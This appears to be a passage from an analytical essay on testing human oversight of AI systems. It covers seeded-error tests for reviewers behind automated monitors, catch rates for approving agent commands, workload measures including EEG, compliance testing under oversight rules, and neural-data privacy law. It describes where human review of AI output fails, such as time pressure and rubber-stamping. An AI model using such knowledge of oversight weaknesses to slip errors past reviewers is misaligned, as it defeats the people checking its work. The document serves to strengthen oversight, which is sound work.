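*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives precedents from other fields for testing people on cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for people who review AI activity inside leading AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

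Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This combined figure is useful to a regulator, but it can be low even when the reviewers catch nothing. If the monitors catch 95 of 100 flaws and the reviewers miss the other five, the figure is 5%. A study therefore also has to report the share of flaws the reviewers caught out of those they had a chance to see.

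The choice of errors can greatly change the result. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on pairs of different faces that face recognition software had wrongly matched. With the software on its strictest setting, the reviewers' detection rate fell by more than half compared with lower settings, because the software made fewer errors but the remaining ones were harder to spot. Detection also differed between algorithms that were about equally accurate. An employer who plants crude errors, or errors from last year's model, will probably get a catch rate that is too high, so the best errors to plant are the current system's own.

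*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) defines effective oversight as both detecting faulty outputs and intervening appropriately. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, only slightly more than the 17% they revised where it was right, though some of their own ratings may not have needed revision. The test should therefore record the overseer's final decision as well as any doubts.

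The results should also include time per item, because people can often catch more errors by working more slowly. In the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A catch rate measured without time pressure would be little help in predicting how many errors people would catch at that pace.

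People also behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues note, so results from seeded errors probably overstate everyday performance. Tracking real errors that are discovered later provides a partial check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record the severity of each defect, whether a person had reviewed the output, and how long the defect went unnoticed. Companies can't calculate a catch rate from these records, because undiscovered defects are missing from them, but the records do cover errors that arose in ordinary work.

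### Equal workload, unequal catch rates

Suppose 34 developers try two versions of the permission prompt, A and B. Each session has 200 commands, 20 of them dangerous. The average results are:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw TLX | 42 | 42 |
| Dangerous commands caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Safe commands rejected (false alarms) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Time per command | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |

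The TLX scores could be equal because A takes more effort and B is more frustrating. An employer with only the questionnaire would conclude that the choice doesn't matter. Theta might be higher with A, since people read for longer, but higher theta wouldn't be evidence that the extra reading led to more catches.

Part of A's advantage may be that it makes people more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such results, separates suspicion from the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. It measures that ability as:

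- d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For A, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and for B it is 0.13 + 1.64 = 1.77. If users of B became suspicious enough to raise their false alarms to 10%, the theory predicts they would catch 69% of dangerous commands. So about 14 points of A's 25-point lead come from greater suspicion, and 11 come from being better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

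Whether A is worth using depends on how long false alarms take to sort out. At five minutes each, A adds 45 minutes per session for false alarms and about 17 for slower reading. That is 62 minutes for five more catches, or about 12 minutes per catch. If only one command in 200 were dangerous, as might happen at work, A would catch only 0.25 more per session, and each extra catch would take about four and a half hours. This assumes that the catch and false-alarm rates stay the same when dangerous commands become rare, which they may not. An employer might still accept the extra time to protect a live database, but not a test server.

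### Pupils, second tasks and system logs

Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and an eye tracker can measure this without a cap or gel. He and colleagues cite a study of a simulated space-station robot arm in which time pressure increased pupil activity. But pupils respond strongly to light. If the developer switches from a dark terminal to a white web page, her pupils will shrink however hard she is thinking. Pupil size is most useful when the researcher controls screen brightness.

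A second task tests for spare capacity more directly. In the robot arm study, participants sometimes had to press a button when they heard an alert. The researchers calculated how much this slowed the main task:

- Dual-task cost = (time with alerts − time without alerts) / time without alerts

In the easier placement task, urgent alerts slowed people by an average of 20.2% with the joystick and 7.1% with gaze control. Over all conditions, the relative slowdown was also smaller with gaze control (p = 0.02), and people answered the alerts about equally well in both modes. He and colleagues infer that gaze control left more capacity for the alerts. The difference may be partly mechanical, because under gaze control the robot keeps moving while someone answers an alert, whereas a joystick user may have to stop. The same problem would arise in measuring the spare capacity of a developer supervising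 an agent. Her speed and accuracy on the second task would be a better guide than the slowdown in the first, though the second task itself adds to her workload.

System logs are the least intrusive option. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose using data a submarine already records to estimate the load on a crew member who monitors cybersecurity alerts. Load would count as high if, for example, there were more than 15 nearby vessels or had been three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. When load is high, the system would hold back low-value alerts and let AI handle more of them. It would still send some randomly chosen cases for human review so that the crew member doesn't get used to approving everything.

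Conklin and colleagues describe their rules as candidates that need calibration, and they haven't tested whether the estimates predict worse reviewing. The idea would be easy to try with developers by logging the number of waiting prompts, the length of each command and the time since the last break. Such a log measures task demand rather than workload itself. It would give an expert and a beginner facing the same prompts the same score, and it couldn't show that either had stopped reading. But it is so easy to collect that any EEG system for adapting the pace of prompts should have to outperform it.

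### Testing compliance with oversight rules

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test for effective oversight under Article 14, neither of which depends on workload scores.

One way to assess human oversight is with a checklist, where an auditor confirms that overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. This is cheap, but a company can pass while its overseers miss most errors. The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. This provides much stronger evidence, but it requires people who can run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test,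 for instance after an update to the AI or a change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test, perhaps by adding the test when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. For example, a trained developer with a working stop button may still approve everything. It would be safer to use the checklist first to find obvious gaps, then require a seeded-error test wherever a missed error could do serious harm.

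If overseers fail the test, their NASA-TLX ratings may help explain why, but a bad catch rate should still count as a failure when the ratings are good.

### When an employer records brain signals

Some employers already use brain sensors. Piedmont Exedra's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* describes headbands that monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners, and reports that a Chinese power company has sent workers home because of readings from sensors in their hats. A researcher it quotes expects employers to start by monitoring fatigue and later use the data in management decisions. EEG from a workload study would carry the same risk, since employers could later rank developers using recordings made to compare two prompts.

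California Governor Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits public and private employers from using AI-based surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect neural data, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. Neural data means information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, which includes EEG.

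Accounts of the bill's safety provision differ. Piedmont Exedra described an exception for brain data used for safety, while Barnes & Thornburg read the provision as covering only tools that don't fall under the ban. Both were writing before the governor signed the bill. It is also uncertain whether a simple band-power formula would count as AI, though a trained classifier probably would. A California employer should get legal advice on the final text before recording anyone's EEG.

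Elsewhere the rules vary. Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025) explains that Colorado requires consent to process neural data, whereas California's earlier privacy law gives people a limited right to opt out and also covers employees. The state bills introduced in 2026 generally require consent too (Cooley, 2026). In the European Union, the general data protection rules apply to neural data, although they don't mention it specifically. The AI Act restricts AI that infers emotions but allows AI to infer physical states such as fatigue, a distinction that Langer and colleagues find hard to apply. Mental workload fits neither category neatly, and a model trained to predict the frustration rating from EEG would come close to inferring an emotion.

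Consent gives limited protection at work, because a developer may worry about what happens if she refuses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes a similar point in its analysis of *AB 1883* (2026), that people shouldn't have to trade their privacy for a job. Where EEG is lawful, an outside research team should keep the recordings, give the employer only group results, and delete the raw data by a fixed date. Nobody outside the team should know who declined. Individual catch rates and NASA-TLX answers deserve similar care.

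### A minimal protocol

For the command summaries, or any similar change, a sound basic study would go as follows:

1. Write down the decision the study is for, the main outcome (normally the catch rate) and the smallest difference that would change the decision. Work out the sample size from that difference.
2. Have the same developers use both versions, half of them starting with each, at a realistic pace and for a realistic length of time.
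3. Plant errors taken from the current system's own mistakes, matched for difficulty between the versions. Tell the developers that some commands are tests, without saying which, and make sure that no planted command can actually run.
4. Record every final decision, including rejections of safe commands, and the time spent on each command.
5. Give NASA-TLX straight after each session in the same format, with a question about sleepiness. If a session has a quiet part and a busy part, ask about them separately. Report the raw score and all six ratings.
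6. Leave EEG out unless the question concerns particular moments that ratings would disturb. If it does, fix the electrodes, frequency band, time window and expected direction beforehand, and test whether EEG improves on the logs and reading times.
7. Introduce the better version for some shifts or teams first, repeat the seeded-error test after a few weeks, and keep a record of real errors that anyone discovers later.
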